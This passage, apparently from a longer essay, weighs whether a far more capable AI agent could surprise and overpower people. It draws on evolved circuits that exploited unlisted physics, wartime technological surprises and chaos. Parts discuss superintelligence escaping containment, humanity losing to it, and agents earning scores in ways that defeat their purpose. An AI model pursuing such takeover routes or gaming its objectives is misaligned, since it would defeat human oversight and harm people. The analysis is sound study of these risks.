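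"The best strategy" means something different in the open world than it does in chess. With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so a best move always exists, even if nobody can find it. Shannon imagined two perfect players who look at the pieces and, without making a move, either agree to a draw or see one of them resign. In the open world, a strategy can only be the best of those people have listed, judged against the circumstances they have listed.

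*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to package 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible. The manufacturer can calculate the answer with geometry, but no one can calculate the best design for an aircraft's flight control system, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain. Even the soup problem is a small world only as long as nobody questions the list of possible containers. The cylinder that uses the least tin is as tall as it is wide, but a sphere would use about 13% less and a carton would use none.

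Leaving something out of a small world can also distort the probabilities inside it. Suppose that a convertible is worth 3 units to its owner in a sunny summer and 1 unit in a rainy one, and that each is equally likely. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny is then worth 1.5 units, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is rainy is worth 0.5. Someone who sees a person value the tickets this way, and who treats "a convertible" as a prize of fixed value, will conclude that the person thinks sunshine is 75% likely. Savage gives the general formula:

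$$Q(B) = \frac{E(h-g \mid B)\,P(B)}{E(h-g)}$$

Here $P(B)$ is the person's real probability for the event $B$, $Q(B)$ is the probability that the small world implies, and $h$ and $g$ are the better and worse prizes. The two probabilities match only if the average advantage of the better prize is the same whether or not $B$ happens. The person's choices can be perfectly consistent within the small world, so checking them for consistency won't reveal the error. More computing power won't reveal it either, so a very capable agent can make the same mistake if its model omits something important.

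An agent can still outperform people in a large world without finding the best possible plan. But observers lose a way to set an upper bound on what it might achieve, because they can compare its plan with the best one they know but can't show that no better plan exists.

### A circuit that used parts it wasn't connected to

Two experiments at the University of Sussex show how physical objects can offer options their designers never listed. Both used artificial evolution, in which a computer makes random changes to a set of designs, tests them, and builds the next set mainly from those that scored well.

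Adrian Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. He used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to specify. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

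That would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to keep track of periods around 100,000 times longer than its parts' reaction time, which many people thought was impossible.

The computer began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, sent in ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by recombining the better strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

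At first, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. At generation 2,550, the output waveforms would have seemed, in Thompson's words, "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays voltages as they change.

Thompson tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing the connections showed that only about half of the cells and wires could affect the output. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant value, and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell fixed. Thompson did some of this by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, because some cells had effects too small for the program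 to detect.

Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no connected path to the output. One of these cells sent its result nowhere, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson held it constant. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. Later tests indicated that they fine-tuned delays in the signals passing next to them.

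It was even harder to explain how the circuit measured time. In later tests, the researchers detected no activity in it during an input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output correctly reflected the pulse's length. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The researchers guessed that some unintended part of the chip was slowly storing or losing charge, but they couldn't confirm it.

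This was a mechanism surprise. An engineer who saw the wiring diagram beforehand would have had good reason to expect the circuit to fail, because it depended on properties of the chip that the diagram doesn't show.

Thompson also explains why engineers don't design such circuits themselves. They split a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and combine them into larger parts in the same way. In effect, they turn a piece of silicon into a small world where an unconnected cell has no effect. But that holds only for circuits that follow the design rules, and the evolved circuit didn't.

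### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Paul Layzell wanted one that ran at 25 kHz without capacitors, the charge-storing components that normally set the timing. Electronic switches on a board could connect ten transistors in any arrangement. A computer set the switches, measured the output 20 times over 2 milliseconds, and scored it for being strong, steady and close to the target frequency.

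In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only real oscillation, and the search made no progress, because random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate. Layzell therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise. With that change, 10 of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. The circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to get a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. They fed into a nominally open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the input sensitive enough to pick up the waves.

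One observation supported this explanation. When someone put a hand near one of the circuits that didn't oscillate, its output voltage rose and stayed high, then fell if the person was electrically grounded. Only a circuit with an extremely high input resistance would respond like that.

Unlike Thompson's circuit, the radio was only an option surprise. Any electronics engineer who hears about the aerial and the amplifier can see why it worked. Nobody had thought of it because nobody had counted the circuit board and the nearby computers as components.

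Other circuits from this line of work depended on lab equipment that happened to be connected or nearby. One stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring it, because current had been flowing to ground through the instrument. Some of the successful oscillators ran until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Both searches made random changes and kept those that scored well, with no model of electronics or radio. Because neither search used foresight, the experiments don't test whether an agent can predict better than people. They do show that usable options existed outside the experts' list and that a blind search could find them. An agent that understood physics could look for such options deliberately.

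Bird and Layzell argue that no practical simulation could have produced the radio. Programmers have to specify in advance how each component responds to its surroundings, and they include only what they think is relevant. An agent that trains entirely in a simulation is limited to the options its programmers included, deliberately or by mistake.

### What openness takes away

These searches ran under favorable conditions. No setting could damage Thompson's chip, and a reset cleared the effects of each test before the next one. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, or 250,000 tests, took two to three weeks. At one test a day, the same search would take almost 700 years.

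In most open domains, a test takes longer than a day and nobody can undo it. A company that raises its prices may wait months to see the effect on profits, and by then its competitors have changed their prices too. A general can't rerun a battle under the same conditions, because the enemy remembers the first attempt.

Good scores are also hard to design. In Thompson's earlier attempts, the score only registered whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search failed because small improvements earned nothing. Layzell's score rewarded small improvements, but it also rewarded circuits that acted as radios. People who want an agent to run a business or win a war face the same trade-off. A score that counts only final success gives the agent little to learn from, but when a score credits intermediate signs of success, the agent can earn it in ways that defeat its purpose.

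An agent in the open world also lacks the exact rules that chess programs plan with. Layzell's team simulated the evolved oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, but the simulated versions didn't oscillate. An agent that plans with an imperfect model will sometimes be wrong in ways that only a real attempt can reveal.

Solutions that exploit the details of one setting often fail in another. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range it was exposed to during the search, but made errors when a light bulb heated the chip or a breeze chilled it. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance there. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, which would favour sturdier designs. This is practical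 for chips because the tests can run side by side, but nobody can set up ten copies of a national economy to test a policy.

An open world makes it easier for an agent to surprise people but harder for it to acquire superhuman skill. Even a fairly incompetent agent can surprise everyone, as the tic-tac-toe program did, but to succeed reliably it must know which tricks will work again. However, people also lack exact rules, quick scores and easy retries in the open world, and an agent only has to cope better than they do. Knowledge can also replace many trials, as when engineers who understand heat and pressure design a new air conditioner without needing 250,000 attempts.

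### Are almost all real domains rich?

Arbital claims that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world affect many other things. Thompson's unconnected cells are a good example. But many effects are useless to an agent. The same entry notes that a pebble thrown on Earth changes the gravitational pull on the Moon, yet nobody expects even a very intelligent agent to steer the Moon by throwing pebbles. The claim depends on effects that an agent can control and that people have overlooked, and there are far fewer of these.

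"Almost all" is also hard to test, because nobody has agreed on how to count domains. Anyone could invent thousands of trivial ones, such as pouring three litres of water out of a two-litre jug without refilling it, and declare most domains bounded. Arbital acknowledges that the wording is vague and offers a more exact version, which says people should give at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. That oracle is an imaginary system that can only report whether a mathematical statement has a proof from the standard axioms of set theory.

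This version is much weaker than "almost all". Someone could accept it and still think that any given superintelligence will probably be containable. It also applies only to superintelligences, so it gives no estimate for weaker agents. Arbital doesn't derive the figure of one in three from any data. The figure makes more sense as a rule of caution, under which people have to justify treating a domain as narrow before they rely on that assumption.

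Physics and chemistry sometimes provide that justification. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change the number of protons, so no sequence of them can turn lead into gold. *Strong uncontainability* accepts this limit even for an arbitrarily smart agent, because people have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know the physics behind them.

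The entry also includes an argument against trusting such limits. People in the 10th century couldn't have anticipated 20th-century technology, though they were the same species as the people who built it, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of nature. But better science has ruled out options as well as adding them. Many medieval alchemists thought they could make gold from lead with the right reagents, so on this question they overestimated what a cleverer person could do.

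The entry draws a weaker limit from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, distant civilisations could have reached Earth more easily, and their absence would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore some evidence against such travel, but much weaker than the evidence chemists have about lead.

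Even the firm limit on turning lead into gold rules out only one method. Particle accelerators can turn lead into gold in minute quantities, and someone who wants gold can sell the lead and buy some. The second condition for a rich domain concerns whether people can show that a goal is out of reach, and ruling out one method rarely shows that. Physical law sets firm limits when the goal itself is physical, such as getting more energy out of a machine than went into it.

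Most goals in business, war and politics depend on what people will do, and no known law about what a message can persuade its reader to do is nearly as reliable as the chemistry of lead. The claim that the open world is rich is well supported in those domains. It is weakest for physical tasks where people know both the permitted means and the laws that govern them.

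## When has new technology surprised experts, and what does that prove?

A technological surprise is harm or disadvantage from a rival's technology that one's own experts had not expected or had ruled out. Experts sometimes rule out a machine that a rival is already building, even when they know the relevant physics. People who think advanced agents will exceed human foresight often cite such episodes, because a rival with better technology is the closest historical parallel to a rival with better ideas. The Second World War and the early Cold War provide good cases because experts wrote down their opinions at the time, and historians could later compare them with the other side's files.

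### The V-2 rocket

Through most of 1943, British ministers and scientists argued over whether Germany was building a rocket that could hit London. Germany was building one, now usually called the V-2. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war, follows the argument month by month.

The British had early warning of German rockets in November 1939, when an anonymous informant sent their naval attaché in Oslo a report that mentioned rocket experiments and a research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The report covered so many secret projects that some officials suspected a hoax. The British heard almost nothing more about rockets for three years. Then agents and prisoners of war began to describe trials of a long-range rocket, and in June 1943 reconnaissance aircraft photographed rockets at Peenemünde.

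Estimates of the rocket's size varied widely. In the *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (26 June 1943, National Archives), intelligence officers who were sure the rocket existed put its weight at 40 to 80 tons, three to six times the true figure.

| Estimate | Length and width | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army paper, April 1943 | 95 ft long | about 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
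| First government inquiry report, May | 20 ft by 10 ft | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| Air intelligence, June | 38 ft by 6–7 ft | 40–80 tons | not given |
| Third inquiry report, June | 38 ft by 7 ft | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
| Meeting of scientists, November | not given | 60–70 tons | 10 tons |
| The real V-2 | 46 ft by 5.5 ft | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

Most of the British experts assumed that the rocket burned cordite, the solid propellant they knew, which led to such a large weight. In a rough calculation, a cylinder 38 feet long and 7 feet wide holds about 41 cubic metres. Cordite weighs about 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, so filling the cylinder would take about 66 tonnes. The V-2 actually burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, which are both lighter than cordite, and much of the space inside the rocket held no fuel.

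Solid fuel also made the range hard to explain. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is

$$v = u \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $u$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ is the starting weight and $m_1$ is the weight once the fuel has gone. The V-2 burned about 9 of its nearly 13 tons, so $m_0/m_1$ was about 3.25 and the logarithm about 1.18. In a solid-fuel rocket, the fuel burns inside its own container, so the whole container must be strong enough to hold the pressure. Suppose that this leaves only half the weight for fuel. The logarithm is then 0.69, and the final speed is 41% lower if the exhaust speed is the same. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it falls by about two-thirds. Making the rocket bigger doesn't help if the proportion of fuel stays the same. A second stage would help, and so would firing the rocket from a gun. British experts proposed both.

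They pictured a rocket so huge and awkward that some people doubted it existed. The leading sceptic, Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell, argued at a meeting of the government's Defence Committee on 29 June that the Germans were unlikely to spend so much effort on something so unwieldy. He suspected that the uncamouflaged objects at Peenemünde were decoys, meant to distract from a real weapon such as a flying bomb. Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the inquiry, replied that nobody would stage a hoax that would most likely get their own research station bombed.

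The committee sided with Sandys, and on 17 August nearly 600 bombers attacked Peenemünde. The decision was sound even though the estimates behind it were badly wrong. Cherwell was also partly right, because Germany was developing a flying bomb there.

In late summer a British fuel expert named Lubbock visited the United States, where he saw liquid rocket fuels and a pump that could force them into a combustion chamber. Within days of his return, he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket with the dimensions shown in the photographs. Ten of the eleven scientists on a committee then agreed that a single-stage rocket of that size could carry one to five tons for 200 miles, which was close to what the V-2 could do.

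However, the experts didn't revise everything they had inferred from assuming the wrong fuel. In August, Sandys had reasoned that a rocket of such size and weight would need firing sites with railway access (*Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, 1943). In November, scientists were still discussing 60 to 70 tons and looking for giant mortars. *Lost In Space* (Hunt) describes months of searching for launch tubes that didn't exist, and bombing raids on sites wrongly identified as launchers. The Germans eventually fired the V-2 from small concrete slabs or open ground, using vehicles that were easy to hide.

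By August 1944, the physicist R. V. Jones and his colleagues in air intelligence had examined V-2 wreckage from Sweden and Poland and worked out that the rocket carried a warhead of about a ton and needed no special launcher. But on 7 September, with the Allies advancing through northern France, Sandys announced that the attacks on London were over. The next day, Germans in The Hague fired a V-2 that killed three people in Chiswick.

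The main mistake was assuming that liquid fuel delivered by a pump wasn't an option, which led to the bad weight estimates. Liquid fuel wasn't a German secret. The American engineer Robert Goddard had launched a rocket powered by petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926, and Hermann Oberth had published a treatise on liquid-fuel rockets in Germany in 1923. German experts had doubted liquid fuel too. In January 1932 the head of the German army's rocket programme reported that black powder was still the only practical propellant. Walter Dornberger, who worked under him, had to persuade him to keep funding liquid fuels.

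### Farm Hall and the critical mass

In the summer of 1945, British intelligence held ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August they heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the most influential scientist in the German nuclear programme, said he didn't believe a word of it. He suggested that some American dilettante had fooled the authorities.

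Heisenberg had already made the same mistake in a prediction. In the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, he recalls that about a year earlier a contact in the Foreign Office had told him of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Asked if this was possible, he had answered "with complete conviction" that it was not.

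Whether a bomb was feasible depended largely on its critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a nuclear chain reaction can keep growing. The material was uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Heisenberg's estimates changed several times that evening. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, complained that Heisenberg used to tell him 50 kilograms and was now saying two tons. Heisenberg replied that it might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms.

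Later that night he worked out a figure. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, explain his reasoning:

1. To release the energy of about 10,000 tons of TNT, the bomb must split the nuclei in about a kilogram of uranium-235. That is roughly 10^24 nuclei.
2. Each split nucleus releases two neutrons, which split two more. Reaching 10^24 takes about 80 doublings.
3. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres in a random direction before it splits a nucleus. After 80 such steps, it will typically be $6\sqrt{80} \approx 54$ centimetres from where it started.
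4. The lump of uranium must therefore have a radius of 54 centimetres.

Heisenberg said that this would weigh about a ton. A uranium sphere of that size weighs about 13 tons, but the more serious mistake is in step 4. He required the lump to be so large that a neutron's descendants could wander through all 80 generations without leaving it. A chain reaction doesn't need that, because if each fission releases two neutrons, one can escape and the reaction will still sustain itself. It grows as long as, on average, more than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. The critical radius is therefore similar to the length of a single step. If the radius is 6 centimetres, Heisenberg's own figure for that length, the sphere would weigh about 17 kilograms.

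Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had used the right method more than five years earlier. In a memorandum of March 1940, they calculated the size at which a sphere of uranium would produce neutrons as fast as it lost them through its surface. Their answer, a radius of about 2.1 centimetres and a mass of about 600 grams, was far too low. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 52 kilograms, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

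Frisch and Peierls underestimated the uranium-235 needed for a bomb by a factor of almost 90 because they overestimated how easily fast neutrons split it. They took the average distance between fissions to be 2.6 centimetres, when it is about 17. Heisenberg's figure of 6 centimetres was closer, but Frisch and Peierls, who foresaw the bomb, used a better method. They were also lucky to err on the low side, because a bomb that needed less than a kilogram of uranium-235 sounded worth pursuing.

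Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never worked out the critical mass because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. On 14 August, eight days after the news of Hiroshima, he outlined a proper calculation for his colleagues, so he had evidently been able to do it all along. Germany's physicists hadn't checked their wrong estimate because they assumed nobody would pay for the separation plants. Karl Wirtz said the Germans had one man working on separation, while the Americans might have had ten thousand.

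Historians still argue about how much Heisenberg knew. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) warns that the recordings no longer exist, and that the British transcribed only the parts they thought important, most of which survive only in English translation. The journalist Thomas Powers used the transcripts to argue that Heisenberg deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. Bernstein and Cassidy find absurd the idea that he understood the physics but hid this even from Hahn in private. Heisenberg's changing estimates and the elementary mistake in his calculation fit their view better.

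### A bug without a battery

In 1945 a Soviet youth organisation gave the American ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States with a listening device inside. The carving eventually hung in the library of his residence. The device had no battery, wires or electronic components. American security staff found it in September 1952.

*The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) describes how the device worked. It was a copper cylinder about two centimetres long, with a rod-shaped aerial about 23 centimetres long. A membrane thinner than a human hair closed one end, and a metal disc sat just behind it. Soviet operators in a nearby building or van aimed a strong radio beam at the carving. The cylinder resonated at about 1,700 megahertz and sent some of the signal back. Speech made the membrane vibrate, which changed its distance from the disc and therefore the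 cylinder's electrical properties. This made the returning signal vary in strength with the sound, so a receiver could turn that signal back into speech.

The searches failed mainly because the device worked only while someone was beaming radio waves at it. NSA's *"The Thing" and I* describes how, in autumn 1951, an American officer picked up a conversation from the ambassador's office on a radio receiver. His assistant walked around the office, announcing each corner aloud, and the signal quickly disappeared. Technicians later took the room apart and found nothing. Staff had also scanned the carving with a metal detector that year, without result.

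In September 1952 Joseph Bezjian, a security technician, pretended to be the ambassador's house guest and had his equipment smuggled in. That evening the ambassador dictated a fake secret memo so the Soviets would switch on the beam. Bezjian traced the signal to the carving within minutes of entering the library.

The Soviets may not have been listening for all seven years. Reuvers and Simons think they were, but the NSA account says the carving was probably in storage at first. The State Department's security service estimated that the device had been in the residence only since 1949. The hollow inside the carving was also larger than necessary, which suggests it once held a bigger device.

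The basic idea was available in the United States. Winfield Koch of the electronics company RCA had filed a patent for a microphone of this kind in April 1941. Léon Theremin, who designed the Soviet device, had worked with RCA before returning to Russia in 1938. But his way of connecting the aerial was different from the patent's and more difficult, so he may have come up with the idea independently.

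FBI technicians examined the device on 16 and 17 September and had explained how it worked in a memo by the 23rd. They had to borrow test equipment because their own didn't work properly above 400 megahertz. Security staff had missed the device because they looked for things that transmitted by themselves and had little reason to consider an object that only reflected a signal from outside.

### Radar-jamming foil

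A technology can do great damage even when both sides foresee it. Early in the Second World War, British and German scientists each realised that aircraft could blind radar by dropping strips of metal foil. A strip half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly, so a cloud of strips looks like many aircraft. The main German radar for directing guns and fighters used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres, so the strips needed to be about 27 centimetres long.

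The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that Britain held the foil back for fear that the Germans would copy it and use it against British radar, and that similar fears stopped the Germans from using it. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* says that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was so alarmed by test results in 1942 that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures. Some work must have continued, because *Düppel considerations*, a chronology of the German work, lists calls for countermeasures from October 1942 and a test report the following January. But German radars still had no effective protection by the summer of 1943.

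The British modified their own radars to limit the effect of foil before Churchill approved its use. In an account preserved in the newspaper archive Papers Past, he recalls that his experts expected it to cut bomber losses by more than a third. On the night of 24 July 1943, 746 bombers sent to Hamburg dropped 92 million strips of foil. German radar operators saw echoes equivalent to about 11,000 aircraft. Britain lost 1.5% of the force. The historian Alfred Price, quoted in the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*, gives about 6% as the normal loss rate for Hamburg.

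The advantage didn't last. Losses rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% in the next three Hamburg raids. Instead of guiding each fighter to a particular bomber, German controllers began broadcasting the path of the whole bomber stream, which the foil marked, and let fighter crews find their own targets. By early 1944, most German night fighters carried a new radar that the foil didn't affect. British losses over Germany averaged 6.3% that January, and in March the RAF lost 95 of 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg.

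German experts knew the foil would work, and they made none of the mistakes found in the other three cases. They faced only a choice surprise, over when Britain would use it. Their leaders did too little with what the experts knew. Michael Handel, a scholar of military surprise quoted in the National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026), called the German policy "ostrich-like". He advised assuming that the enemy knows as much as oneself.

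### How new were these technologies?

The National Academies' report, written for the US Army, divides technological surprises into four types: major scientific breakthroughs, which it describes as rare, secret projects suddenly revealed, unexpectedly fast progress, and new uses for existing technology. The V-2 was mostly a secret project, the atomic bomb came sooner than German physicists expected, and the Great Seal bug put known radio components to a new use. In all three cases, the surprised experts already knew the underlying physics.

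This is why the experts caught up so quickly once they had a clue. Lubbock sketched a plausible liquid-fuel rocket in a few days, Heisenberg corrected his calculation in eight days, and the FBI's technicians explained the bug in about a week. These were option surprises, whereas an air conditioner would have been a mechanism surprise to a medieval householder.

The cases are therefore good evidence that experts can overlook a strategy in their own field, but not that a rival can produce mechanism surprises. The usual examples of mechanism surprises involve people separated by centuries of science, rather than by a few years of secret work.

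### Surprise doesn't require a stronger opponent

Handel also studied military surprise attacks. James Wirtz, writing in Military Strategy Magazine, assembles his ideas into a theory with five propositions:

1. A complete surprise temporarily removes the defender, so the attacker can do things that would be impossible against an alert opponent.
2. This attracts the weaker side, which can't reach its goals in an ordinary fight.
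3. The riskier a plan looks, the less the victim believes in it, and the less risky it becomes.
4. The stronger side judges the plan as if its own forces would be ready and resisting.
5. Once the surprise wears off, ordinary fighting resumes and the stronger side's advantages count again.

Wirtz applies the theory to the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier. Officials dismissed it as unrealistic because they imagined Hamas fighting its way past an alert Israeli army. Days before the attack, they thought Hamas could break through the border barrier in only a few places. About 4,000 attackers broke through in around 30 places and killed about 1,200 people. Officials misjudged the plan even though it involved no new science. Cherwell reasoned in a similar way when he decided the rocket was too extravagant to be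 real.

In *Strategic Surprise*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, the historian Azar Gat lists 13 wars in the 20th century that began with an attempted surprise attack, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All 13 attacks achieved surprise. The defenders could usually see troops massing at the border, but they took the buildup for a bluff, an exercise or a defensive measure.

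One objection is that failed attempts may be missing from the list. Gat replies that historians know 20th-century wars too well to have overlooked a failed surprise attack at the start of one. Another objection is that an attacker who sees that the other side is ready can wait. Gat accepts this, but finds it astonishing that every decision to go ahead still succeeded. His reply doesn't really remove the problem, because if attackers cancel when they expect to fail, the list will contain mostly successes even if defenders often prevent attacks by being ready.

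Thirteen cases are also too few to show that surprise almost always works. If one attempt in five failed, a run of 13 successes would still happen about one time in 18. Gat himself gives an exception from February 2022, when American intelligence publicly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and was only two days out on the date.

"Success" on Gat's list means only that the defender was unprepared. Germany and Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all achieved surprise and later lost the war. A weaker side that misjudges what will happen next can still catch a stronger opponent off guard, so surprise is weak evidence of superior foresight.

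### From past surprises to more capable agents

The historical argument for expecting surprises from advanced AI is inductive. People in every century have failed to foresee much of the technology built in the next, and have sometimes declared it impossible. An agent much more capable than people would therefore probably find technologies that people now can't imagine, and might find them quickly.

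In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare people facing a superintelligence to Aztecs facing Spanish ships and guns for the first time. An Aztec who heard that the strangers had sticks that could kill at a distance would have had little reason to believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should expect to lose to a superintelligence even though they can't say how it would win.

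The first problem is that people remember the V-2 and Hiroshima because the experts were wrong, and tend to forget the weapons that experts correctly called impossible. British intelligence heard about many of those in 1943. One prisoner, a tank expert who had been reliable on other subjects, described a 120-ton rocket with a range of 1,800 kilometres and a warhead of 60 to 80 tons. The officials who doubted him were right. Experts also err by expecting too much. The Ministry of Home Security once calculated that rockets could in theory kill 108,000 people in London in a month, but it assumed ten-ton warheads, which were ten times as heavy as the V-2's.

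A defender of the induction can reply that experts don't have to be wrong often, because people trying to stop an agent have to be right about every route it could take. Suppose experts have ruled out 50 routes, and each judgement has a 95% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 judgements are correct is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. This is a strong reply, but it shows only that a working route probably exists. The agent still has to find it among the 50 and make it work, and nearly all of its guesses would fail. The errors also aren't independent when a single law of physics rules out many routes at once.

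Sceptics can also point out that none of the winners was more intelligent than the losers. Germany had Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, but the Allies had more money and more workers, their factories were bombed less, and they kept their project secret. Secrecy mattered in Germany too. *The German V-2* (Dornberger, 1963) reports that most of the regime's top officials didn't know about the rocket before the spring of 1943. The Aztec comparison has the same weakness. The Spanish had better weapons because of centuries of accumulated technology, not necessarily because they were cleverer than the Aztecs.

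This objection is correct about the cause, so the cases can't show how much an increase in intelligence would help. But intelligence could still matter a lot. Much of what the losing experts lacked was already public, including Goddard's work and Koch's patent. An agent that had read everything, and that checked every assumption as carefully as Frisch and Peierls checked the critical mass, would have a real advantage over experts who hadn't. If people can surprise equally intelligent rivals by knowing a little more, a smarter agent with the same extra knowledge should surprise them at least as often.

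Rivals also adapt. Germany largely recovered from the foil within about six months. The CIA and British intelligence built their own versions of the Great Seal bug, and the Soviets then built detectors to guard against those copies. Hunt concludes that the V-2 had no appreciable effect on the outcome of the war. These cases fit Handel's fifth proposition and suggest that a surprising technology usually gives a temporary advantage.

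People can adapt only if they survive the first use with enough strength left. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, and whatever part the bomb played in that decision, nine days was too short to develop a defence against it. Kuwait recovered after Iraq overran it in 1990, but only because a coalition of other countries rescued it. No outside power could rescue humanity as a whole. The human ability to adapt is therefore reassuring about surprises that do limited damage, and it is a reason to prepare to recover from them, but it offers little reassurance about a surprise that is immediately decisive.

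These cases give the most support to the objection that the technology took years of experiment. Dornberger's team took about twelve years to get from early rocket work to the first fully successful V-2 flight in October 1942, and almost two more to make the rocket ready for use. Engineers had to fire it repeatedly to find its faults. In trials in Poland up to March 1944, they attempted 57 launches, but only 26 rockets left the ground and four reached the target area. When rockets broke up, the engineers first blamed heat and packed them with glass wool. This reduced the problem, but the real cause turned out to be a structural weakness near the front.

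Copying could be slow too. The FBI had two working replicas of the Great Seal bug within three months, but it took a Dutch laboratory working for the CIA until 1965 to make a similar device that was reliable and easy to reproduce.

Someone who expects more from advanced agents can answer that much of this time was lost to mistakes that better reasoning would have avoided. Dornberger also spent years fighting for money and support, and his engineers lacked computers that could simulate a flight. Removing these obstacles could cut years from a project like the V-2. However, some of the delay came from physical work. Frisch and Peierls argued in a few pages that a bomb was possible, but producing enough uranium-235 for the first one took another five years and enormous factories.

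## Do chaos and slow feedback limit every agent?

Sceptics expect even the most capable agent to face limits, including slow physical work, such as producing uranium-235, and chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so quickly that nobody can predict where the system will end up, however well they understand its rules. If these limits are tight enough, an agent far more intelligent than any person might have only slightly more foresight.

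### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked out a simple case for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Three round disks of radius $R$ stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless pinball board, at least $L$ apart. The ball never loses speed, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Someone who knew exactly where the ball started could draw its whole path with a straightedge and compass. In practice there is always a small error, which grows as follows:

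1. A ball heads for a disk along a line that passes the disk's centre at a distance $b$. It strikes the surface at an angle $\theta$ from head-on, where $b = R\sin\theta$.
2. A second ball travels parallel to the first, a tiny distance $db$ to one side. It strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference is $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$.
3. Each ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so the directions of the two balls now differ by $2\,d\theta$.
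4. By the time the balls have travelled a distance $L$ to the next disk, they are about $2L\,d\theta$ apart.

Putting these together gives the new gap between the balls:

$$db_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db$$

If the disks have a radius of 2 cm and stand 5 cm apart, the gap between the two balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. In 12 bounces, a gap the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, grows by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit a disk in the centre, the other would miss it completely. Starting with a much smaller gap wouldn't help, because in quantum mechanics, the more precisely someone fixes a ball's position, the less certain its velocity becomes.

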